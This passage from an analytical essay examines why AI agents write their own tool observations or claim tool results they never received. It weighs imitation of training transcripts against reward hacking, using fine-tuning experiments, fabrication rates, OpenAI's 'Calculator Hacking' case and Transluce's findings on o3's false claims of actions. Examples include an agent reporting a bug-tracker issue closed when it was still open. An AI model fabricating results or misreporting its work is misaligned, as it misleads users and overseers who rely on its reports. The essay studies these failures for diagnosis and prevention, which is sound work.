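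A model also has to stop very reliably to complete a long run without writing its own observations. Suppose a model stops correctly after 98% of its calls, in a harness that never cuts it off. If the calls are independent, the probability of 50 clean calls in a row is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so a 50-call run has about a 64% chance of containing at least one self-written observation. To reduce that chance below 1%, the model would have to stop correctly after about 99.98% of its calls. Real run-ons probably cluster in certain tasks or formats, in which case fewer runs would contain one, but those runs would contain several.

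Sampling settings can hide the problem. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their models with a top-p of 0.95, so the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. If the end-of-call token has a probability of 98% after every call, it reaches that threshold alone and the model never runs on. At a temperature of 1 without the cut-off, the same model would run on after 2% of calls.

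### What happens when training includes the tool's side

Zhang and colleagues compared the two values of λ by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, on 50,000 terminal sessions in which an agent types commands and reads what the terminal prints. The sessions came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so reward may have influenced the text. The sessions contain 710 million tokens, about 45% of them in observations.

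That proportion also matters for stopping. The agent's tokens and the prompts share the other 55%, so moving λ from 0 to 1 reduces each agent token's share of the loss to at most about 55% of its former value. The end-of-call tokens lose weight too, although the number of examples of stopping stays the same.

Apart from the mask, both versions of each model were trained the same way. Each made one pass through the data, then had 135 steps of reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with a program checking whether each attempt succeeded. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt with the average of its group, and applied no loss to observations.

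The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, each attempted 16 times. In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts. ECHO, explained below, is a variant of the reinforcement learning stage.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
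| No fine-tuning | 1.2% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| SFT, λ = 0 | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| SFT, λ = 1 | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| SFT, λ = 0, then GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| SFT, λ = 1, then GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| SFT, λ = 0, then ECHO | 5.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| SFT, λ = 1, then ECHO | 5.9% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

Right after SFT, training on observations made little difference to the 4B model and slightly hurt the 8B model. After GRPO, the 4B model with λ = 1 beat the action-only model at every number of attempts. The 8B model with λ = 1 did worse on a single attempt but solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for the action-only model. Intermediate values of λ at 8B gradually traded single-attempt success for more tasks solved at least once. On 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data, λ = 1 also improved single-attempt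 success after GRPO, from 9.7% to 13.9% at 4B and from 12.7% to 14.2% at 8B.

These differences are modest. The 3.4-point gap at pass@16 is a little under two standard errors, and the standard errors account only for random variation between attempts, not for variation between training runs. The experiment gives a decent reason to doubt that masking observations always helps performance, but I wouldn't put it more strongly than that because it covers only two models from one family.

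Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of commands the model keeps trying. After GRPO, the 8B model with λ = 1 spread its probability over more arguments, flags and file paths, and it had changed less from its starting point. Sampling from the action-only model at a higher temperature didn't narrow the gap at pass@16, so extra randomness alone didn't reproduce the effect.

For self-written observations, the prediction results are more interesting. Zhang and colleagues gave the 8B models 300 held-out sessions and measured how well each predicted the real terminal output, token by token. The model with λ = 1 did better than the base model, but the action-only model did worse over most of the output. The gradients may explain this. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients for predicting commands and predicting output have a cosine similarity of 0.83, so an update that improves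 the prediction of commands also improves the prediction of output. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, that overlap disappears, and action-only training no longer helps with the output.

So ordinary SFT does erode a skill that the imitation hypothesis relies on, which is predicting observations. But this doesn't show that SFT makes models write observations less often. The test supplied the real session up to each token, so it didn't measure whether the model would stop or keep writing. A model that predicts terminal output less well could still write its own observations just as often, with less realistic results.

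Zhang and colleagues don't report the decisive figure, which is how often either version writes an observation itself. Their remark that deployed agents never generate observations describes the division of labour in their set-up and isn't a measurement. Every terminal observation in their SFT data begins with the words "New Terminal Output:", so a first count should be easy to get by searching the agents' own turns for that phrase.

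The task scores are weak evidence against frequent format-breaking run-ons at λ = 1. An attempt that fails because of its formatting scores zero, so frequent run-ons of this kind should have lowered the λ = 1 scores, but the two versions were level at 4B after SFT. However, more than nine in ten attempts failed anyway, and many of those failures could have included run-ons that nobody counted.

In two control experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the 8B model only on observations, or on actions first and then only on observations. Neither version solved any tasks, although the untrained model solved a few. They conclude that predicting observations can't replace learning to act. It would be useful to know what these models wrote where a command should have been. Terminal output would mean that imitation had led them to write the tool's side of the session in the agent's turn, while broken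 formatting would mean that they had only lost the ability to act.

In another control, the observations came from the wrong sessions, and the single-attempt success rate at 8B fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. This suggests that the model learns which output belongs to which command, not just what terminal output generally looks like.

ECHO, a method from another group, continues observation training during reinforcement learning. It adds a next-token loss on the observations in the model's own attempts, with a weight of 0.05 in these experiments. If the run-on rate were higher after ECHO training than before it, the cause could be either the reward or the added imitation. Separating the two would require a GRPO run without the extra loss.

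Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, go much further and train a model to write tool responses on purpose. The model alternates between an acting role, where it makes a call, and a rehearsal role, where it writes the response, and the reward for completing the task trains both. The 8B version averaged 32.9 across three agent benchmarks, compared with 28.5 for the Qwen3-8B model it started from. Extensive practice at writing observations evidently doesn't ruin a model's ordinary tool use when its instructions make clear which role it has. But these are task scores too, and they don't measure how often the model writes a response itself when it should wait for a real tool.

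### The usual advice, and the evidence for it

Most practical advice is to keep tool results out of the loss. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) gives the agent's reasoning, calls and answers a loss weight of 1 and tool results a weight of 0. Verma warns that training on tool results teaches a model to "hallucinate the environment", writing what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling it. The loss still falls smoothly, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

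This warning is nearly the same as the imitation hypothesis, but Verma doesn't support it with run-on rates for models trained with and without the mask. The argument is strongest for formats in which an observation directly follows a call, and weaker where the model has also learned to emit an end-of-call token, for the reasons above.

Other developers mask observations for different reasons. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries and check them with tools. During reinforcement learning, they exclude the rows the database returns from the update, partly so that the model doesn't memorise them. They also note that the model didn't generate those tokens, so including them would corrupt the update.

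That second reason is specific to reinforcement learning, and it matters for deciding whether imitation or reward causes models to write their own observations. When an attempt scores above its group's average, the update raises the probability of every token that the mask includes. If a programming error includes the observations, the update also raises the probability of text that the database returned. Reward could then strengthen the habit of writing observations even though the scorer never evaluated them.

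In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) train models that write code to crop and inspect images. They mask observations during SFT so that the model learns to produce code and answers rather than predict feedback from the environment, and they describe this as essential for stable training. Many of the observations are images, which these models can't write, so a self-written observation could contain only the accompanying text, such as the program's printed output or a verdict on whether the crop was useful.

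They also mask the first call in transcripts where the agent makes a poor crop and then a better one, because otherwise the model would learn to make a mistake on purpose before correcting it. This presumably also removes the end of the first call from the loss. The model has plenty of other chances to learn to stop in 457,000 training examples, but the rule shows that masking text to prevent one habit can also reduce training on another.

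Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, hides observations during reinforcement learning to prevent "reward leakage", since in that system a second language model writes them.

The main results in these works are task scores. Kakkar and colleagues report that 74.3% of their model's queries return the right rows on a standard benchmark, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy on visual questions and the share of correct answers that came with a useful crop. These figures show that a system trained with a mask can work well, but not how the same system would have behaved without one or how often it wrote its own observations.

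### Ordinary mistakes that teach a model to run on

A developer can follow the standard advice and still fail to teach the model to stop, most simply by shifting the mask by a token or two. Suppose the first call in the library example occupies tokens 41 to 52, the end-of-call token is 53, the tool's label is 54, and the observation begins at 55. The correct mask gives tokens 41 to 53 a weight of 1.

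| Tokens with weight 1 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 41–53 (correct) | The model learns to write the call and stop. |
| 40–52 (one too early) | The end-of-call token drops out of the loss. |
| 42–54 (one too late) | The model also learns to write the tool's label after the end-of-call token. |
| 43–55 (two too late) | The model also learns to write the first token of the observation. |

It is easy to misalign the mask by one token, because training compares the prediction at each position with the token at the *next* position, and a programmer can align the mask with the wrong one. When the format has an end-of-call token, shifting the mask one token too early does the most damage, because it leaves that token out of the loss, and no other part of the call teaches the model to stop. In a plain-text format without such a token, a late shift is worse, because it trains the model to begin an observation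 immediately after the call. Either shift hardly changes the average loss, since it affects only a token or two per call.

The end-of-call token can also drop out of the loss without any shift. This happens if a program builds the mask from the text of each message and the chat template adds the end token afterwards. It also happens if a trainer pads short examples with copies of the end token and then excludes every copy from the loss, including the real one. The model then learns to write calls but gets no practice at ending them.

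Verma describes a related fault with Qwen3.5. A common training library finds the assistant's tokens by looking for a pair of tags in the chat template, but Qwen3.5's default template doesn't have them. Depending on the version, the library either stops with an error or gives every token a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing and keeps any run-on habit it already had. If the developer responds by switching the mask off, the model trains on everything, including tool results.

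Verma's remedy is to add the tags around the assistant's content. But if the closing tag comes before the token that ends the turn, the repaired mask covers the call and still leaves out the signal to stop.

A mismatch between the templates used in training and in deployment can cause run-ons even in a model that has learned when to stop. Verma notes that transcripts from one model must be converted into the exact format of the model being trained on them, including the special tokens around calls and results. Suppose the training transcripts end each call with one token, but the harness waits for a different one. The model emits the token it has learned, the harness doesn't recognise it, and generation continues. In the training transcripts, the tool's label and an observation usually come after that token.

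The value of λ does matter here. A model trained with λ = 1 has been trained extensively to write an observation from that point, while an action-only model has to rely on what it learned earlier. Masking observations may therefore serve as a backup when the handover fails, which would be a better argument for the standard advice than the claim that masking teaches a model to stop. Comparing the two versions in a harness that ignores the end-of-call token would test this.

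Training and evaluation stages often differ, even in careful work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their SFT, reinforcement learning and evaluation set-ups format observations differently, use different generation templates and end sessions in different ways. Both versions of each model faced the same differences, so comparing them is still fair, but an absolute run-on rate from such a pipeline could partly reflect the change of format.

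Verma lists six checks on a mask, among them that it has one entry per token, that it gives tool results a weight of 0, and that the model's free-running output is valid. None specifically covers the end of a call. A developer could add a check that the token after each call's last character is the end-of-call token and has a weight of 1. After training, the developer could measure the probability the model assigns to that token on held-out calls.

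## Models that write on past the function call

In most agents, the harness stops generation at the end of a tool call, so models can be seen writing their own observations mainly when this cut-off is missing or fails. The ReAct format uses an early cut-off that has been widely copied.

### The stop string in ReAct

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) mostly prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without further training. For questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, they put six worked examples in the prompt, each written by hand as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. The model's context therefore already contains several searches, each followed by its results, before the new question appears.

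Here is what happens next in the library example, with and without a stop string.

| Step | Stop string at "Observation:" | No stop string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes a thought and `Action: search[Harwick library hours]`. | The same. |
| 2 | The model begins a new line with "Observation:" and generation ends. | The model writes "Observation:" and generation continues. |
| 3 | The harness runs the search and inserts "Fri 9:00–16:00". | The model writes "Fri 9:00–17:00". |
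| 4 | The model answers that the library closes at 4 p.m. | The model answers that the library closes at 5 p.m. |

In the right-hand column, the harness receives all of this as one piece of text. Depending on how its developer wrote the parser, it then runs the search, reports an error or accepts the answer.

In their error analysis, Yao and colleagues sampled failed answers from ReAct and from a method in which the model reasons from memory without searching. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without searches and none of the ReAct failures. An agent that writes its own observations is also working from memory, but its guesses look like search results.

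They also fine-tuned two smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories, training them to produce the observations as well as the thoughts and actions. This is λ = 1 without an end-of-call token, so the fine-tuning itself taught the models to keep writing past the function call. They report the models' accuracy, but not how often the models did this.

The ReAct code stops generation at the label numbered for the current step, such as "Observation 2:". *ReAct 论文注解*, bob798's Chinese-language annotated guide to the paper, explains that this keeps the model from making up search results. If the model miscounted and wrote "Observation 3:" instead, generation would not stop there.

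The paper's code repository, *ReAct Prompting* on GitHub, directs people with other tasks to LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. According to its documentation, LangChain's ReAct agent adds the stop string by default "to avoid hallucinates". Developers can turn this off, for instance if their model doesn't support stop strings.

So LangChain's developers expected models to write observations. It is much harder to learn how often models would do so, because the stop string cuts off the output where an observation would begin. The log contains the same text whether the model would have stopped after the action or invented a page of search results.

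Some of the evidence may be recoverable from logs. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that the company's API reports whether generation ended at one of the developer's stop strings, and which one. Anyone with logs from a ReAct agent on such an API could count the calls that ended at "Observation:". The count would show how often a model started an observation, but not what it would have written next.

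LangChain's prompt makes such a count harder to interpret. It specifies a format that includes the line "Observation: the result of the action", with a note that the steps can repeat. A model that follows this literally will write the observation too. Some run-ons in ReAct agents may therefore come from following instructions rather than from a habit learned from transcripts.

### Role markers and native function calling

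Newer models mostly use *native function calling*, in which the developer trains the model on a fixed format for calls and results. The format marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which ordinary text can't reproduce by accident.

OpenAI's documentation of the harmony format, which its open gpt-oss models use, describes the sequence for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a reasoning message and closes it with an end-of-message token. It then opens a second message in the assistant role, addresses it to the function `get_current_weather`, writes `{"location":"San Francisco"}` and emits an end-of-call token. The inference software must stop generation at that token. The harness runs the function and adds a message with the function's name as its role and `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}` as its content. It then opens an assistant message,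 and the model continues from there.

This is a much better boundary than a line of text, but the model still writes much of the structure itself. Between the reasoning message and the call, it writes the token that starts a message and then a role. To write its own observation, the model would need to write the same token followed by a different role, the function's name. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who blogs about coding agents, notes that tool calls in general are text with special markers, and that models produce them because they were trained on examples of the format.

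Judging by the format, a model could keep writing past the function call in two ways. The inference software might fail to stop at the end-of-call token, as it does when the templates don't match. Or the model might close the call with the ordinary end-of-message token, which doesn't stop generation because the model uses it after every piece of reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives no rate for either.

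A developer who uses a commercial model through an API is unlikely to see the first kind. The provider's servers stop sampling at the end of the call, so the model writes nothing after it, and they pass the call on as structured data. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the developer's application then runs the function and sends the result back in a message with the tool role.

This may be why well-documented cases of a model writing a complete tool message under native calling are so hard to find. Most published reports concern something else. For example, *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools*, a forum post with code and data, describes Qwen3 claiming to have used search tools it didn't have and narrating invented results, rather than writing a tool message. Llama models and Kimi did not do this. The experiment had only 6 to 14 trials per condition.

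therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* (2026), describes a case with a real tool. A Claude coding agent wrote in a summary of its changes that a malicious instruction had appeared when it read a file, and added that the text was not actually in the file. The user concluded that the agent had invented the attack. The false text is about a tool's output, but it appeared in the agent's own summary, so it doesn't show a model writing the tool's turn.

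### Thirteen models in a harness without a stop string

Gurram's counts remain the largest relevant set. The prompt in Gurram's ReAct harness gave the tools' names and descriptions but not their parameters. All models ran at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token, so a model wrote past the call only when that token continued the text. A model that would have continued 40% of the time under ordinary sampling might never have done so here.

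The table's last column gives the rates from Gurram's rule as a share of all traces. The column before it uses the language-model judge's labels.

| Model | Traces without a tool call | Of these, traces that claim a result (judge) | Fabrication rate (rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81 of 200 | 46 | 18.0% |
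| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 24 | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12 of 50 | 9 | 18.0% |
| o3-mini | 6 of 50 | 4 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | – | 0.0% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 of 200 | 52 | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60 of 200 | 16 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 200 | 0 | 0.0% |

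The fabrication rate closely follows the share of traces without an executed call, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But it combines how often a model goes without an executed call with how often it then claims a result, and these don't always rise together. GPT-4o-mini made no executed call in 60% of its traces, and claimed a result in only about a quarter of those. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always made an executed call, but it claimed a result in 28 of the 30 traces where it didn't. Refusals and statements of what the model intends to do don't count as fabrication. Neither do answers with a placeholder such as "[temperature]" where the value should be, although a model that runs on and writes one has still failed to wait for the tool.

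The 462 proprietary traces that contain both an action and a final answer in one completion support the imitation hypothesis only where an observation stands between the two. A model that copies ReAct transcripts should follow their pattern and write one. Leaving it out looks more like a chat assistant's habit of finishing the job in a single reply, which could come from example conversations or from reward. Traces without an observation line would therefore be weak evidence against imitation, at least as an explanation of those traces.

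Gurram has released step-by-step records for the proprietary models, which may include the full completions needed for a text search. The open models' records contain only the final answer and the number of steps, so searching the completions of Hermes, which has the highest rate in the table, would require rerunning the experiment.

Even without the completions, one could also test whether the model wrote observations after the lost calls by rerunning Qwen2.5-14B in the same harness with a stop string at "Observation:". The stop string cuts a completion short only if the model writes that label. If the share of traces with a tool call rose from 61% to near the 93.5% that Gurram found under native calling, most of the lost calls must have had an observation after them. If the share hardly moved, the model had been skipping the observation, and the stop string, which is the usual safeguard,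 would not have helped.

In a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 different tasks, 13.8% of runs gave a confident answer without a successful call when the tools were simulated, compared with 11.6% when they were real. The difference is within the 10-point margin that Gurram set in advance, which suggests that the simulated tools are less of a limitation than they might seem. GPT-4.1's rate, however, was 8.8 points lower with real tools.

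The harness matters far more. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the tools' parameters, its accuracy on ordinary runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The fabrication labels have not yet been checked against human judgement. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gurram has withdrawn several claims made in earlier versions. Gurram says that the rates apply only to these models in this harness, and that a stop string, native function calling or a rule against answers that follow an unexecuted action would remove much of the problem.

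### Why the same model behaves differently in another format

The imitation hypothesis predicts more run-ons in a format like ReAct, which resembles public transcripts, than in a native format with a trained end-of-call token. Qwen2.5-14B's 61% and 93.5% at least differ in the predicted direction.

Almost every other explanation also predicts this result. Moving from a ReAct harness to native calling usually changes the text that ends a call, the program that recognises the call, the rule for what happens if an answer follows it, and how much information the model gets about each tool's parameters. Any of these changes could raise the share of executed calls, even if what the model had imitated were the same.

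The provider's software can determine whether tool calling works, even when the model stays the same. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling*, a blog post by LiveKit, which sells infrastructure for voice agents, reports that Google's open model Gemma fails at tool calling with one provider and succeeds with another that runs identical weights. The second provider's software recognises Gemma's tags as a call, while the first passes them through as text. LiveKit has an interest in blaming the provider's software, but the example is easy to check, and imitation can't explain why identical weights give different results.

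Such faults can also come and go. In *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported function calls that arrived as plain text. A reply, apparently from Google staff, suggested that an infrastructure change was the cause and promised to reverse it. Users still saw the problem with some models afterwards, so the thread doesn't establish a single cause.

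In these two cases, the harness failed to recognise the model's calls, and neither case includes an invented observation. They are relevant because, with an unrecognised call as with a missing stop string, the software doesn't hand over to the tool, and whatever the model writes next takes the place of the result.

A useful experiment would vary only the format and keep the harness the same. The prompt would describe the tools equally well in each version, nothing would stop generation after a call, and the researcher would search the raw output for observations. If run-ons were common in a ReAct-like format and rare in a format with a trained end-of-call token, learned continuation would be the best explanation. It would also help to test an invented format with unfamiliar labels, because the model would have seen no transcripts in that format from which to copy run-ons.

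Even a clean result would not rule out reward as a cause in released models. Ronacher notes that models go through both ordinary training and reinforcement on examples of their tool format. He also found that the newest models in one family handled a particular tool schema worse than older ones. Reinforcement learning might have taught a model to stop after a call in its native format without changing its behaviour in other formats. The difference between formats would then reflect where reward had been applied, and imitation would explain only what remained.

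### Copying from the context window alone

A model can also pick up a pattern from its current conversation, without any change to its weights. In the TechNewsWorld article *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development company Quarterback, describes a coding agent that seems to have done this.

The agent's software saved space by replacing old turns with summaries. A full turn has a user's request $u$, a call $c$, a result $r$ and the agent's answer $s$. If the summary keeps roughly the request and the answer, then a long session looks like this to the model:

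$$u_1, s_1, u_2, s_2, \dots, u_{n-1}, s_{n-1}, u_n$$

The best-fitting continuation is $s_n$, an answer without a function call. In long sessions, the agent began to answer this way. When asked to close an issue in a bug tracker, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed," but the issue was still open.

The developers responded by adding a text marker $m$ to each summarised turn, listing the tools that had actually run, so the pattern became $u_1, s_1, m_1, u_2, s_2, m_2$ and so on. The agent then began writing the markers itself, still without calling any tools. Its false turns went into later summaries, where nothing distinguished them from genuine ones, so the number of bad examples grew.

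The same model made its calls correctly in fresh sessions, which suggests that the context was the cause, although a long session differs from a fresh one in other ways. The article doesn't identify the model or whose system this was, and it includes no transcript or count. There seems to be no separate first-hand report. The article's title is also too strong, because by Cavale's account the agent was reporting work it hadn't done even before the marker existed, and the marker changed what those false reports looked like.

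A public code change documents a similar case better. A log on Traces, a site with records of coding-agent sessions, includes the description of a fix to a toolkit called pi-mono. To avoid an error, the toolkit had been converting certain past tool calls into text of the form "[Tool Call: name]". Gemini 3 then wrote text in the same form instead of making real calls.

In another log on Traces, the developers' agent replaces this text with a longer note. The note explains that a different model had called the tool earlier, and ends, "Do not mimic this format - use proper function calling."

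CoClaw's *Model outputs '[Historical context]' / tool-call JSON instead of a normal reply*, an unofficial help page for the agent program OpenClaw, reports that users received replies containing the note itself, including the instruction not to mimic it, and that their tools didn't run. CoClaw blames models and providers that don't support function calling properly, which may well explain why no call went through but not where the words came from. A developer had written that sentence for this purpose, so the model almost certainly copied it from its context. It also seems unlikely that a reward for impressive answers would lead a model to show it to a user.

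Other developers have had the same problem. A GitHub change titled *fix* adds an instruction to a memory tool after a model wrote the text that normally announces a lookup without doing the lookup. In *Ai agent is not calling tool some time , if connected with memory*, a forum thread started by naseef, another user's agent made its first call correctly and then wrote "Calling My_Tool with input" instead of making the second. The imitation included an identifier like those that software normally assigns to calls, which suggests that the model was copying the record of an earlier call.

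Context can also have the opposite effect. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) reports that when a developer asked a model to summarize the key facts after about 100 messages of calls and results, the model wrote another tool call. Yao and colleagues saw a similar problem in ReAct, where the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop.

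In all of these examples, the model copied a call, a record of a call or an answer, but never a tool's output, so they support the imitation hypothesis only by analogy. They do show that a released model will reproduce text that software had put into its context, with no reward for that particular text. The same mechanism could lead a model that had never trained on a tool transcript to write its own observations when given a ReAct prompt with six worked examples. A run-on under such a prompt therefore can't establish the weak form of the hypothesis, so a test on a base model needs a prompt with no observations in it.

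## The rival explanation: reward for results that look real

Imitation can explain how a model becomes able to write search results. But a released model has usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, and if that training rewarded invented results, the reward could be the main reason the model still writes them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem by comparing two reward functions. The true reward measures what the developer wants, and the proxy is the score that training uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward earned by a model that behaves according to $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* if there are two behaviours $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

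$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score while the work gets worse. One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

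Almost every proxy reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all behaviours are available, including random mixtures, the only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank every behaviour identically or when one of them is constant. Showing that invented results could fool a grader therefore establishes very little. The reward explanation also needs evidence that training moved the model towards inventing results.

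A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes, is closer to what one would measure. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a proxy that correlates with the true reward for that policy. The proxy is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it does worse than the reference on the true reward:

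$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For tool use, the natural baseline is the same model after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. If that model already invents results for 5% of its tool calls, a 5% rate after reinforcement learning is not evidence of reward hacking.

### How an invented result earns a score

Suppose the search tool is down during training, and the model makes eight attempts at the question about Harwick library. A grader gives each final answer 1 if it matches the correct one, 4 p.m., and 0 if it doesn't. In six attempts, the model reports that the search failed and scores 0. In the other two, it invents a page of opening hours, and one of those pages happens to contain the right time.

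The average score is 1/8. GRPO, described earlier, compares each attempt with its group's average, so the lucky attempt gets a weight of +7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8 (some versions also rescale these weights). The weights of the two attempts that invented results add up to +6/8, and those of the six honest attempts add up to −6/8. Training therefore pushes the model towards inventing results, even though one of the two inventions was wrong.

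Now suppose the tool works. Six attempts wait for the result and answer correctly, and the two that invent a result again give one right answer and one wrong. The average is 7/8, so each correct attempt gets +1/8 and the wrong one gets −7/8. The waiting attempts total +6/8 and the inventing attempts total −6/8, so the same grader now trains the model to stop inventing results.

The reward explanation is limited, because a grader that checks final answers favours inventing tool results only where guessing does at least as well as using the tool. That could happen when tools break, when the answer is easy to guess, or when calls are so slow that attempts run out of time.

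A grader that judges appearance is easier to exploit. For example, a language model might grade the whole transcript on whether the evidence supports the answer. If it sees the transcript as plain text, an invented page looks the same as a real one, and may well score better because real pages are often messy or off topic.

Reward can reinforce a self-written observation only if the model gets to write one during training. If the training harness stops generation at the end of every call, the model never does, so the reward explanation requires a gap in the harness or a call that the harness fails to recognise. Narrated results don't depend on such a failure, because the model always writes its own final answer. Reward is therefore a more natural explanation for narrated results than for self-written observations, and most of the published evidence about reward concerns narrated results.

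### Creating, amplifying and failing to penalise

The claim that reward caused the habit can mean three things. Reward might *create* the habit, taking it from, say, almost never to 20% of calls. It might *amplify* an inherited habit, say from 5% to 20%. Or it might only *fail to penalise* the habit, which then stays near 5%. Even creation needs a first accidental example for training to reinforce, so creation and amplification differ in degree.

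A failure to penalise the habit doesn't meet either definition above. The definition from Skalse and colleagues requires the worse behaviour to score strictly higher on the proxy, and here it only scores the same. Imitation would still be the cause of the habit, and the developer's mistake would be failing to correct it.

OpenAI has described a fairly clear case of reward creating a deceptive behaviour, which its staff called "Calculator Hacking". According to a passage from OpenAI's post quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment, and OpenAI calls it a novel form of misalignment. The tool really ran, so the observation was genuine, but the model gave the false impression that it had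 looked something up. The case still shows that a faulty reward can teach a model to fake research.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows for both explanations. It states that a model may learn to deceive from deceptive text in pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in which tricking a fallible grader earns a high reward. To reduce deception, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with disabled tools or tools that returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

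| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Responses flagged in production-like conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first row shows fabrication after tool failure. The o3 figure is far above the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, where that model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error status. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an explicit error evidently doesn't guarantee an honest answer from every model.

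The drop from 61% to 11% shows that the behaviour probably responds to reward, but an inherited habit would too, so the drop doesn't prove that reward caused the behaviour in o3. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, and the tests closely resemble the situations that OpenAI trained on. The production figures are less affected by this resemblance. They come from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. On OpenAI's own labelled data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

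OpenAI has continued to measure this in newer models. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the replies automatically. One category is the use of a calculator tool to avoid citations, carried over from GPT-5.1. OpenAI concludes that very significant increases in deceptive behaviour are unlikely. However, these comparisons between releases don't show at which stage of training a behaviour entered a model.

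### What Transluce found in o3

The best-known case dates from April 2025, when Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, reported that a pre-release version of o3 had described actions it never took. Transluce counted 71 claims by the model to have used an external laptop. It also found that OpenAI's o-series models, which are trained at length to reason before answering, made such false claims at higher rates than the GPT-series models, but it warned against treating this as a general comparison of the models.

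The warning is sensible, since conversations that probe for a failure are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The 71 claims show that the laptop was not an isolated case, but they don't establish how common such claims are. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns narrated results rather than self-written observations.

The difference between the two series fits the reward explanation, because the o-series had more outcome-based reinforcement learning. But Transluce suggested several possible causes, and some of the others also differ between the series.

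One possible explanation is ordinary hallucination inherited from the base model, which learned from text written by people who own laptops. By itself, this doesn't explain why the o-series would hallucinate this way more than the GPT-series, unless later training suppressed the behavior better in the GPT-series.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it never did a calculation. The same incentive applies in the broken-tool case above, and it could increase false claims even if no grader ever rewarded a model for mentioning a laptop.

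A third possible cause is that the tools were switched off at test time. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes the model using tools, including Python, in its chain of thought, so "I ran this in Python" would often have been true during training. If the model keeps writing that sentence out of habit when the tool is off, the sentence is false. This explanation involves neither reward hacking nor imitation of pretraining text, and running the same prompts with the tool switched on would test it.

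The last candidate explanation is discarded reasoning. If a user asks how the model got an answer and its earlier reasoning is no longer in context, the model has to reconstruct the process and may well invent one. That could explain why a model defends a false claim in later turns, but not why it first made the claim.

### Improvisation or exploitation

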